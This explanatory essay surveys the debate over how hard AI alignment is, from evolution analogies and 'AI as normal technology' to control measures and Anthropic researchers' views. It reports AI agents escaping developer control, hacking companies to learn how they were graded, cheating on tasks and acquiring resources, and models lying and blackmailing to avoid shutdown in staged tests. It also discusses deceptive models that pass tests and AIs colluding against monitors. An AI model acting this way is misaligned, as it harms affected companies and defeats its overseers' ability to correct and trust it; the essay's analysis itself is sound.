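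Modern humans may have driven our closest relatives extinct. Neanderthals and Denisovans lived in Europe and Asia for hundreds of thousands of years, and both disappeared after modern humans spread there. Australia lost most of its largest animals after people arrived, and the Americas lost mammoths and giant ground sloths. The concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study had this history in mind.

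Researchers disagree about how much humans contributed to these extinctions. The climate was changing when many of the American animals died out, and Neanderthals lived in small groups that may have been vulnerable anyway. Some Neanderthals had children with modern humans, so many people today carry a little of their DNA. Africa kept more of its large mammals than other continents did, possibly because those animals evolved alongside people and had time to adapt. If that is right, how fast an AI's abilities grow matters as well as how capable it becomes.

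The comparison is useful to pessimists because it doesn't depend on malice. Hunters killed mammoths for food, not to exterminate them, and the species' extinction could have been a side effect of many hunts. Yudkowsky and Soares expect human extinction to be a side effect too.

Natural selection, which rewards competition, made both humans and gorillas. *The Selfish Machine* argues that intelligent aliens might well share our selfishness and hunger for power, because they would probably have evolved too. Optimists object that AI has no such history, so it has no reason to want to dominate anyone. This counts against the idea that AI will have an animal's instincts, but Soares's argument doesn't rely on those instincts. A system with no desire for power could still take resources from people to use for another purpose.

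A more important difference for the argument is that gorillas didn't train the first humans, test them or decide which ones to keep. AI developers do all three with AIs, and if they can reliably give an AI the goals they want, we can learn little about what it will do from the history of mammoths and Neanderthals. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that training won't give developers that kind of control, and their best-known argument for this is another comparison with evolution.

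### Testing the evolution analogy

Natural selection favoured genes that got more copies of themselves into later generations for millions of years, yet it produced people who use contraception. The argument is that a company that trains a model to be helpful therefore has little reason to expect a model that wants to help. *Selective Breeding as a Better Analogy for Gradient Descent* calls this the book's primary argument for thinking that current alignment methods will fail. (Gradient descent is the standard way of adjusting an AI's internal settings, or parameters, during training.)

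In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the speaker who defends this argument says that the concept of genetic fitness doesn't appear anywhere in our motivations. We have desires that used to lead to reproduction, such as sexual desire and love for our children. Parental love has become less connected with fitness in industrial societies, because people have more ways to make their children happy. Pessimists worry that a more powerful AI would likewise find new ways to satisfy its goals that had nothing to do with what its developers wanted.

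*The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies that people haven't departed so far from what selection favoured. Many want to pass on some of their traits, and having children spreads their genes, so on this view humans are partly aligned with evolution. Yudkowsky's standard for AI is low enough that a partly aligned system might meet it, for example if it cared about keeping people alive as much as most parents care about their children.

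But the AI's concern might be for something that isn't quite a person. On the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky made a "wild guess" that an AI trained to predict humans might come to like tiny human-like things that are easier to predict. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who puts the chance of doom at around 5%, responded in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He thinks a language model predicts text without having prediction as a goal. He argued that human brains also get a lot of training in predicting what we will see next, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make what they see more predictable. He later conceded that this slightly overstated the point about humans, since people can come to dislike unpredictable surroundings.

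This example doesn't show that AI will have the goals its developers want. Yudkowsky and Pope agree that a system trained to do something may not want to do it for its own sake. Pope's main objection is that we can't infer from evolution which goals a trained AI will have, because natural selection and AI training act on different things.

Natural selection acts on the genome, which sets up the human learning process. A person's values and skills are stored mostly in connections between brain cells that form during that person's life, so selection had very little direct influence on those connections. Pope compares the genome to an AI's training code and the brain's connections to the AI's parameters. Gradient descent, however, changes the parameters directly.

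This changes what the contraception example shows, because each person starts with a new brain and learns from the world they grow up in. Pope points out that nobody trained a human on the savannah and then moved the same human to a modern city, though pessimists often treat the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as the place where the trained system went wrong. Ancient and modern people are more like two models trained separately on different data, which you would normally expect to differ more than one model does when tested in two settings.

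Ancestral humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't favor those who cared about it, but language models do learn about human values from their training data. There was no ice cream on the savannah, so selection couldn't act against a taste for it, whereas a developer who sees an AI doing something unwanted can train it to stop.

Soares and others also use evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve in many fields while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes humanity's own leap to culture. For most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two updates a second over a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of natural selection. If culture preserved even one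 part in 10,000 of what people learned, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers don't run billions of steps of learning and then throw nearly all of it away, so Pope thinks an AI couldn't make a similar leap this way.

Pope compares evolution to a carmaker run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but another carmaker can learn almost nothing from this except not to use landmines. The essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, published a long *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, in which he described the essay as an argument about a key historical reference class. Pope replied that Mowshowitz had greatly misunderstood him. He said he objected both to using the human leap as evidence about AI and to attempts to keep evolution as a guide to other aspects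 of AI development.

### What the pessimists reply

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of the book's supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares address Pope's main point without mentioning him. They accept that natural selection shapes a genome while gradient descent adjusts every parameter, but they argue that this difference makes a kind AI less likely.

The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, and much of that is repetitive. That is too little to hold detailed instructions for when to lie. Our ancestors benefited from seeming honest and friendly before they were clever enough to work out when deception was safe. With so little room in the genome, actually making them good friends was a simple way to make them seem like good friends.

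Gradient descent has far more storage to work with than evolution did. Llama 3.1 405B, Yudkowsky and Soares's example, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times the size of the human genome. A model this large can store a vast number of patterns for sounding friendly in different situations, so training is under less pressure to find the simpler solution of making it friendly.

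They also distinguish understanding people from sharing their values. An AI can predict what a kind person would do without being kind, just as you can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk. So Pope's point that language models learn about human values isn't enough to reassure them. They don't think training AIs in simulated hunter-gatherer tribes would help much either. If evolution started again from something like a jellyfish, they would expect different results even by the same method. And among the animals that did evolve, lions routinely kill other lions' cubs.

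Yudkowsky and Soares treat both similarities and differences between evolution and AI training as bad news. They can answer the objection that the comparison is weak evidence if any fact about evolution would favour pessimism, because they are making two separate claims. They use contraception to show that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a creature that wants it. They then use the genome's small size to explain why humans became kind anyway, which stops an optimist from citing human kindness as evidence that intelligent beings tend to turn out well.

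One example is enough to support the first claim, and human evolution provides it. Even Pope accepts that human values are almost totally misaligned with genetic fitness. But to argue from evolution that AI training will *probably* fail in the same way, pessimists must show that the two processes are alike in the respects that matter, and Pope has given good reasons to doubt that they are. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise care with biological analogies.

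Their claim about kindness depends partly on their view that gradient descent favours simple solutions much less than natural selection does. Pope sees no particular reason to think so, and says gradient descent is already strongly biased towards simple solutions. Researchers could study this by training the same network with both methods, but he doubts that even this would capture what selection did to humans, since selection worked on a learning process rather than a finished mind.

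Pope also concedes that AI could still improve very quickly if it does AI research or looks for new training data by itself. He considers it riskier for AIs to keep refining their own data, because the feedback could move them away from human values, but he thinks developers can manage this risk. He says human learning within a lifetime is a better guide to AI than evolution is, but he calls that a very low bar.

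*Selective Breeding as a Better Analogy for Gradient Descent* suggests a comparison that falls between the two positions. A dog breeder who wants gentle dogs can choose the gentlest from each litter. Like an AI developer, the breeder has an aim and can correct mistakes, which is an important difference from natural selection. But breeders and developers both select on visible behaviour, and an AI, unlike a dog, might understand the selection process better than the people running it.

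### Why pessimists treat failure as the default

Yudkowsky and Soares believe an AI will be indifferent to people unless something specific makes it care. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they imagine someone who has studied biological arms but has never seen a robot arm. This person might expect a robot arm to have soft skin and blood, because every working arm they know of has both, but a robot arm works without them. Yudkowsky and Soares think kindness similarly helped evolved creatures with problems that a machine can solve in other ways.

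People who hold this view wouldn't be shocked to learn that only 1% of alien civilisations cared about creatures like us, and they think kindness is much less likely to arise on its own in an AI than in an alien society. Because their prior for a good outcome is very low, they ask optimists for a specific mechanism that would make AI safe, and they aren't satisfied when someone finds a weakness in one of their own analogies.

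Pope, by contrast, expects AI systems to occupy a small part of the space of possible minds, as humans do. Because human writing makes up most of the data for language models, he expects them to resemble us more than a randomly chosen mind would. On his view, training on this data has already pushed AI towards human values. The two sides can agree about how developers train a model and still disagree about whether the result is a humanlike mind or a strange one that has learned about humans.

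They also disagree about which way mistakes are likely to go. Yudkowsky said on the podcast that he must be wrong about something, but that people who build their first rocket shouldn't expect their mistake to make it fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope replied that if Yudkowsky is wrong about how hard alignment is, it's most likely easier than he thinks. Yudkowsky's analogy is about errors in a rocket's design, which usually make it perform worse, while Pope is talking about errors in a forecast, which can go either way. Someone who forecasts almost certain failure has little room to be too optimistic.

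Pope also questions Yudkowsky's judgment of what will be difficult. Yudkowsky once assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for training AI to produce images, couldn't have worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said they worked within a day. This is only one example, and it concerns making AI capable rather than aligned, but Pope thinks someone who misjudges how hard it is to make AI capable will probably also misjudge how hard it is to align.

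The burden of proof also depends on what people plan to do. Soares told Exame that readers should take the book's title as they would take "if our bus goes off that cliff, we'll die". A tree might catch the bus, but it's sensible to stop before arguing about the exact odds. On this view, a company that wants to build superhuman AI has to show that it's safe, rather than others having to prove that it's dangerous.

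You can accept this rule without accepting Yudkowsky and Soares's probabilities. Tom, who puts the chance that AI will try to take power at 5%, could still think that is far too high for a company to go ahead. A catastrophe isn't 95% likely just because a company hasn't proved its AI safe. *Book Review* is sympathetic to Yudkowsky and Soares but less confident. It says only that everyone will *probably* die, but still concludes that building superintelligence under current conditions would be highly unwise.

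Other critics want a fuller argument for the high probability. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't fully explain some of the book's premises. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* calls their case more of an extended metaphor than an argument, and says it offers no theory that data could refute. This last criticism is partly fair. If AIs are safe now only because an attack would fail, a pessimist would also expect a long period without a catastrophe. But some of Yudkowsky and Soares's claims are testable, such as that training teaches AI to cheat and gather resources when this helps it succeed.

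### Restating the case in 2026

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Duncan Sabien returned to that claim on the book's first anniversary. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), they recount how AI agents escaped OpenAI's control and got onto the internet in May 2026, then began hacking other companies in July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. They also investigated their own mortality, pressured one another and chose leaders.

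These incidents are evidence against the view that AIs would stay within their instructions unless a person told them to do otherwise. They are less useful for deciding between Yudkowsky and Pope. Pope expects a system to repeat the kinds of behaviour that earned it rewards, so he too could expect agents to cheat if their training had rewarded cheating. Some agents also took what Yudkowsky and colleagues describe as self-sacrificial action. That would be odd for a system that valued its own survival above all else, but it could make sense if the agents were serving a shared goal.

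Soares sees the incidents as signs of the problem he has been describing. He told Exame that company safety teams are like alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory, which help but don't make the potion of immortality work. He now wants governments to stop attempts to build superintelligence. Companies need tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to train a leading AI model, so he proposes that the United States and China treat these chips like nuclear weapons material, tracking their location and allowing international monitoring. He thinks an agreement between those two countries would be enough to stop any company or other country from building superintelligence alone.

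## The case for manageable difficulty: AI as a technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can stay in control of advanced AI without first solving alignment. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They explained it further that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should control, and that controlling it takes no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be a major one, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

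### From capability to harm

Their argument starts with the long chain of events between an advance in AI and its effects on the world. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, people decide whether to use them, and organisations slowly change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and their workers' jobs around production lines, and the benefits took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics. AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades, because developers couldn't safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road.

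Narayanan and Kapoor think most benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so each stage of deployment is a chance to prevent harm. Faster research wouldn't remove those chances. They write in their guide that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. An AI that became ten times better at inventing drugs would still have to wait for clinical trials.

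Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to loss of control, which they divide into two steps. Greater capability could give AI systems more power, meaning the ability to change their environment, and powerful systems could then act against people. Pessimists doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to ensure that powerful systems have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think people can stop AI systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe.

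Many of their methods come from cybersecurity and from the engineering of other dangerous systems. For example, a company that uses an AI system to pay its suppliers can give the system access to one bank account and nothing else, cap each payment, halt everything if spending passes a threshold, and keep payments reversible for a day. These limits would still apply if the system had a hidden goal that required money.

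Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that alignment alone could prevent misuse. In their March 2024 essay "AI safety is not a model property", they argue that a model writing a persuasive email can't detect whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, because the harm depends on what the user does next. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as in email filters and web browsers. They do credit alignment with making chatbots commercially successful and less harmful.

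### A different question

Alignment could still be hard on this view, and they agreed in their joint statement with the *AI 2027* team that it is unsolved. But they claim that safety doesn't depend on solving it. The guide says that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

Miriam and Tom disagreed about whether a system more capable than humans would attempt to take power. Suppose a third person, Nadia, agrees with Miriam that there is a 75% chance it would. Miriam thinks such an attempt would have a 90% chance of succeeding, but Nadia thinks the chance would be 1%.

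chance of takeover = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

Miriam's answer is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 68%. Nadia's is 0.75 × 0.01, or about 0.75%. Her estimate is 90 times lower than Miriam's, although they agree completely about alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the second number in each multiplication, though they wouldn't offer figures like Nadia's because they think probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis.

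Some of the argument over their essay is about the word "normal". In the 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still felt "pretty abnormal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that building humanlike machine minds would not be normal, because it would mean creating another intelligent form of life. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

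The disagreement would remain even if everyone stopped using the words "normal" and "alignment", as Chalmers's test requires. Suppose an AI system is trying to gain power and is better than any of its operators at finding security flaws. Pessimists expect the operators to lose control of it, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect that operators can contain it if they also use AI and limit what the system can access.

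### Designed rather than evolved

Yann LeCun and others argue that AI will be manageable because engineers design it, so it will lack the drive to dominate that evolution gave people.

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor's case, this is a claim about what AI systems will want, so it is a reason to think alignment is easy. Its defenders therefore have to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's reply that an AI doesn't need an animal's instincts to take resources from people. The claim also makes AI sound more designed than it is, since developers choose how an AI is trained but don't write its goals.

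The two optimistic arguments can fail separately, so someone who accepts both has two reasons for confidence. If LeCun is wrong about drives, the limits on the payment system still apply, so rejecting his argument doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's. LeCun could also still be right that the AI has no wish to exploit the opportunity, even if operators fail to set those limits.

### What aviation did about its failures

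Aviation is a good example of how engineers make a dangerous technology safe without understanding every danger in advance. In 1954 two Comets, early jet airliners, broke up in flight. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out until the metal cracked, imitating the pressure changes of many flights. Manufacturers used the findings to build stronger aircraft.

Decades of this kind of correction have made flying far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, so the risk fell by a factor of about 39.

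Engineers needed regulators' help to do this. Narayanan and Kapoor list aviation among the industries where companies once competed by neglecting safety, along with steamboats, mining and meatpacking. Customers couldn't easily judge how safe a product was, and companies didn't bear the full cost of accidents. Companies stopped competing this way when regulators made them pay that cost. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in self-driving cars, where Waymo, a cautious company, leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

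They admit that social media went differently. When a car crashes, investigators can usually work out whether the car was at fault, but researchers still dispute how much harm social media has caused, and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

The aviation record therefore supports optimism about AI only where people can notice a failure, trace its cause and survive to fix it. They could do all of this if a payment system sent money to the wrong supplier. Pessimists think people would not survive an AI takeover to fix what caused it, and that an AI planning one would try to prevent anyone from noticing.

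There is also a tension in how Narayanan and Kapoor use history. They assume AI is similar enough to past technologies to follow established patterns, such as slow adoption, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. But when they criticise forecasts of catastrophe, they say no useful reference class exists for AI risk. Both claims could be true, because how organisations adopt machines is a separate question from how often machines escape control. If so, the history of electricity and aircraft can't show by itself that the risk of losing control is low.

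### A technology that can plan

The strongest objection to the comparison is that no earlier technology made plans or competed with its makers. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that earlier tools helped people act on their thoughts, while AI imitates thinking and can itself act on the world. It grants that institutions may adopt AI slowly, but treats this as evidence about the institutions rather than about AI. The difference matters for safety testing because an AI that recognises a test might change its behaviour, which a cracked fuselage can't do during an inspection.

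In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his colleagues borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided security threats into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence agency) and everyone else. A good password will stop most criminals, but not Mossad. A spy agency facing such an enemy secures its computers, but it also tries to make sure its own staff aren't working for the other side. Alexander and his colleagues think a superintelligent AI would be more like Mossad than like an ordinary hacker, so they would rather build one that doesn't want to attack us.

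They accept control for weaker systems, as the *AI 2027* team did in the joint statement, because it gives researchers time to find something better. They also agree that control might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable or independent.

The original essay had already addressed part of this. A company wouldn't give an AI system important decisions until the system had done well at less important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This argument covers a system too literal-minded to hide its faults, but not the harder case of a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending.

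Narayanan and Kapoor call deception of this kind an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, which no one can do to a human spy, and that advances in AI will help detect deception as well as enable it. A deceptive system that passed every test would still face external defences, such as financial controls. They also deny that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves. Mossad is frightening because its targets are much weaker than it is, and they don't expect the people defending against AI to be weak.

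This reply depends on defenders being able to trust their own AI. Alexander and his colleagues worry that if the attacking and defending systems are both misaligned, they may make a deal. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using simpler, more reliable systems to supervise more capable ones. A simple system is less likely to collude, but it may be less able to notice when other systems do. So control can reduce how much alignment a safe system needs, but it's less clear that it can remove the need entirely.

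### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them in an evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They think known control methods would have prevented the attack and that OpenAI hadn't used them.

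They also concede several mistakes. The original essay had placed most of the risk in deployment, but these agents did harm while their developer was still evaluating them. Customers and regulators, who might have stepped in at later stages, had no chance to stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor say they paid too little attention to development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

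The second mistake is the most damaging to their case. If safety comes from institutions, good controls help only when companies use them. A pessimist can say that OpenAI had every reason to contain its agents and still didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies should be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

They have also become less relaxed about the technical problem. In 2025 they said control didn't seem particularly hard. They now say controlling AI agents isn't a solved problem, and people will keep control of more capable agents only with enough investment. But they still think extra money would do more good spent on control than on alignment, and they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up.

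They think the incidents support one of their main predictions, that dangerous behaviour would become obvious before it could do serious damage. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms. Pessimists could have expected this too, since they think weak systems will fail when they misbehave. The two views make different predictions about agents that are good at hiding their traces, so these incidents don't test that difference.

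### Why the two views are hard to mix

Narayanan and Kapoor think they and their opponents hold different worldviews. They describe a worldview as a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, reasoning tools, predictions and possibly values that reinforce one another. They assume AI will spread like earlier technologies, so they read the figures on its use as a sign of slow adoption, which makes the assumption look sound. They also reject the usual concept of "superintelligence", so they see little point in asking when it will arrive.

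This affects how each side reads the evidence on doctors' use of AI. Alexander and his colleagues cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and conclude that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, in which a majority of doctors used AI but many uses were mundane, such as typing up dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures come from different questions, and each side chose the kind that suits its view.

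The bundle also determines which news counts as evidence. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, some people who found it disappointing became more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor. The two thought this made no sense, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving quickly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. This is consistent, but it means that much of the evidence other people argue about is, by their account, about equally likely whether they are right or wrong.

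Narayanan and Kapoor warn that anyone who combines parts of their view with parts of *AI 2027* risks contradicting themselves, because the two rest on different accounts of how technology affects society. For example, someone who agrees that the main limits on AI come from outside the technology, but also expects an AI that improves its own code to transform the economy within a year, needs to explain why those limits would not prevent this. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about everything.

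The views in this bundle seem less closely linked than this suggests. The guide itself says that the economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one and doubt the other. *AI is Not Normal Technology* does something close to that. It says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably nearer the truth about the labour market in 2035 but "deeply wrong" that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

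### An argument about forecasting

Alexander's exchange with Narayanan and Kapoor shows how easily people with different worldviews can misunderstand each other. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their original essay that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They think chance decides much of what happens in politics, and that good human forecasters are already close to the best possible accuracy.

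Alexander and his colleagues agreed that such a limit exists but saw no reason to place it at the human level. Someone in 1980 might have taken professional pundits for the limit, and someone in 2010 individual superforecasters, but better forecasters later beat both. Evolution on the African savanna didn't select people for accuracy in forecasting contests, so it would be a surprising coincidence if human brains had reached that limit.

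Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never claimed biology sets the limit on human ability, which they think comes mostly from tools and knowledge. They said better polls, training and AI can all make people's forecasts more accurate. But they argued that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit much from huge amounts of fast calculation, so a well-trained team with fairly simple tools can be nearly as accurate as possible.

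Alexander's history of forecasting doesn't refute this, since Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people with better tools to improve. But their way of comparing people with machines makes it hard for AI to win. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that if people get credit for whatever AI they use, every advance in AI counts as an advance in human ability. It cites chess, where Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person working with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone, but eventually the person stopped adding anything. A fairer test would compare an AI forecasting alone with a skilled team that uses the same AI. If the team did no better, its members would no longer be contributing. *AI is Not Normal Technology* considers the predictions about forecasting and persuasion already false or soon to be.

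The two sides also named different cruxes for the wider dispute. Alexander and his colleagues said it was whether AI would begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become so capable that present-day limits no longer mattered. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed self-improvement because they think the obstacles outside AI would remain. They said Alexander's response mostly talked past them, and they declined to answer it point by point.

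Self-improvement may matter to them more than this suggests. In a footnote to the guide, they say that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. That makes self-improvement at least a partial crux for them too, in the usual sense of the word. They have started to look for evidence on it, and their August 2026 essay "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research" reports two case studies.

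## The case for letting experiments decide, and its limits

Some researchers doubt that comparing AI with mammoths or electricity can show how hard alignment is. They would rather try to align one model after another and study what goes wrong. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) gave an early statement of this view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He thought Yudkowsky was inferring too much from his own experience with the problem. Christiano argued that society had spent very little effort on it, so people mostly didn't know how hard it was.

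Someone can hold this view and still be very worried. Christiano thought powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. He also expected that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late.

### Two readings of the same models

Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger both work on alignment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they agree about most of the evidence. Leike is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls getting nervous in 2025, when developers were using much more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. Some of the resulting models cheated on programming tests or lied, and most of them would blackmail people in staged scenarios to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo about it,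 which he now says didn't age well.

Automated audits did a lot to change Leike's mind. An auditing model puts the model under test in a situation that might lead it to misbehave, and a separate model judges the tested model's behaviour. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Simple fixes also worked well. After Anthropic added some training material aimed at behaviour like blackmail, that behaviour fell to almost nothing and stayed there.

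Leike still describes this as alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. He has no solution for models whose work people can't follow. He plans to build a model that is about as good as people at alignment research, have people check its work while they still can, and let it figure out how to align more capable systems.

A reader of the essay objected that copies of one model would tend to share blind spots, whereas human scientists catch each other's errors partly because they make different ones. Leike also admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on supervising tasks that have no clear right answer, which include some alignment research.

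Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, supports the plan and agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned. He is more worried because he thinks researchers have met only the easy versions of the problem. The misaligned models so far have been easy to catch, since they wrote out their bad reasoning where researchers could read it. On a scale Hubinger takes from his colleague Chris Olah, alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme, or settling P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. If developers only have to remove bad behaviour they can detect, it's a steam-engine problem, and Hubinger doesn't expect them to fail. But he thinks an Apollo-sized problem is still very possible.

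His forecasts show how he uses evidence. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that training a model to predict text would cause catastrophic misalignment on its own. Developers scaled up this training without running into the problem, and he now says 1–5%. Using the middle of each range, this drop implies that he considered what happened about 2.6 times more probable if the danger isn't real than if it is. He had also given a 20–25% chance that training AI on long-term projects, such as running a business, would reward it for gathering resources and power. He reports no similar cut to that estimate, because developers have done little of this training and so have learned little about the danger.

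Leike and Hubinger therefore disagree mainly about how far recent progress can extend. Leike sees a path of small improvements from today's models to an automated researcher. Hubinger warns that people will need to align that researcher first, which may itself require solving some of the hard problems, and that a race between companies may leave the researcher too little time to work. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also reports that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but says the improvement is too small given the higher stakes.

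Leike wrote six months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He had rated GPT-5.2, then a recent OpenAI model, about as aligned as Opus 4.5. The agents in the attack were still under evaluation, so his ratings didn't cover them. But anyone who counts good audit scores as evidence that alignment is going well also has to count the attack as evidence against it.

### Why some people distrust long arguments

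Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks pessimists put too much trust in theory. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes an argument, at least 20 years old, that an AI trained on a great many tasks will learn to seek power, because gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and will eventually take it from people. Amodei calls this "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people mistake for proof. In his experience, neat stories about how AI will behave often turn out to be wrong.

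He thinks the assumption that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal has already proved wrong. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike personalities from human writing, and he believes later training mostly selects among these. This is a good objection to the argument he describes, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because a system with many strange goals could still compete with people for resources.

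Amodei has his own reason to worry about misalignment. AI models develop odd behaviours for many reasons, and he expects some of these to persist, some to be harmful, and the harm to grow as models become more capable. An AI might, for example, conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. Amodei doesn't think anyone can show from first principles that misalignment is even probable, but he takes the risk seriously. His argument has fewer steps that could be wrong than the one he criticises, but it supports a weaker conclusion because it doesn't indicate how often harmful behaviour would occur.

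Christiano thought many of Yudkowsky's points about generalization were roughly right but too sloppy to support a conclusion several steps away. He argued that if Yudkowsky's intuitions came from long experience, they should help him predict better than other people, and Christiano offered to make competing forecasts. *Critical review of Christiano’s disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) treats this dispute about which arguments deserve attention as separate from the dispute about how fast AI will improve.

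An example shows what multiplying the probabilities of steps can and can't do. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps: a company builds a system able to take control, the system has goals nobody intended, tests miss those goals, the company gives the system wide access, the system tries to take control, and nobody stops it. Suppose also that each step has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened.

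chance of catastrophe = 0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

Now suppose safety needs six things instead: researchers find a method that works on systems more capable than people, researchers can tell it works, the leading company uses it, the results survive further training, every other capable developer uses it too, and nobody later removes it. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of safety is 26%.

chance of catastrophe = 1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

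Someone who gave each of the twelve steps an 80% chance would have to believe both answers, so writing out both lists can expose an inconsistency. They would then have to ask which steps the outcome requires. For example, every developer has to use the method only if one unsafe system could do irreparable harm despite all the safe ones. Christiano doubts this, because aligned AI could speed up safety research and leave less room for an unaligned system to grow explosively. Whether one unsafe system could do such harm is a question about how the world works, and people can debate it without deciding what they think of long arguments in general.

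The 80% also has to be the chance of each step given that the earlier ones happened. If one fact about how training generalizes determined all six steps, the later ones would be almost certain once the first had happened, so the chance of all six would be close to 80%. Treating Carlsmith's six premises as independent could likewise make his conclusion look less likely than it is.

Christiano thinks optimists can have several routes to success as well. If six independent methods each had a 20% chance of making AI safe, the chance that at least one worked would be 74%. He argues that hopes have an advantage over fears because people are certainly trying to solve alignment, whereas AI systems will try to cause trouble only if people have already failed at much of it. But the methods may not be independent, and all six could fail together if they all rely on people's ability to recognise a deceptive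 model.

### A test that nobody can repeat

Researchers who distrust these guesses would like to replace them with measurements. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for the most important step. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, they divide AI development into the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. Researchers can test an AI as often as they like in the earlier period, because they will be around to fix whatever goes wrong. They can't do this with the first AI able to take control, because if it's misaligned, nobody will get to try again.

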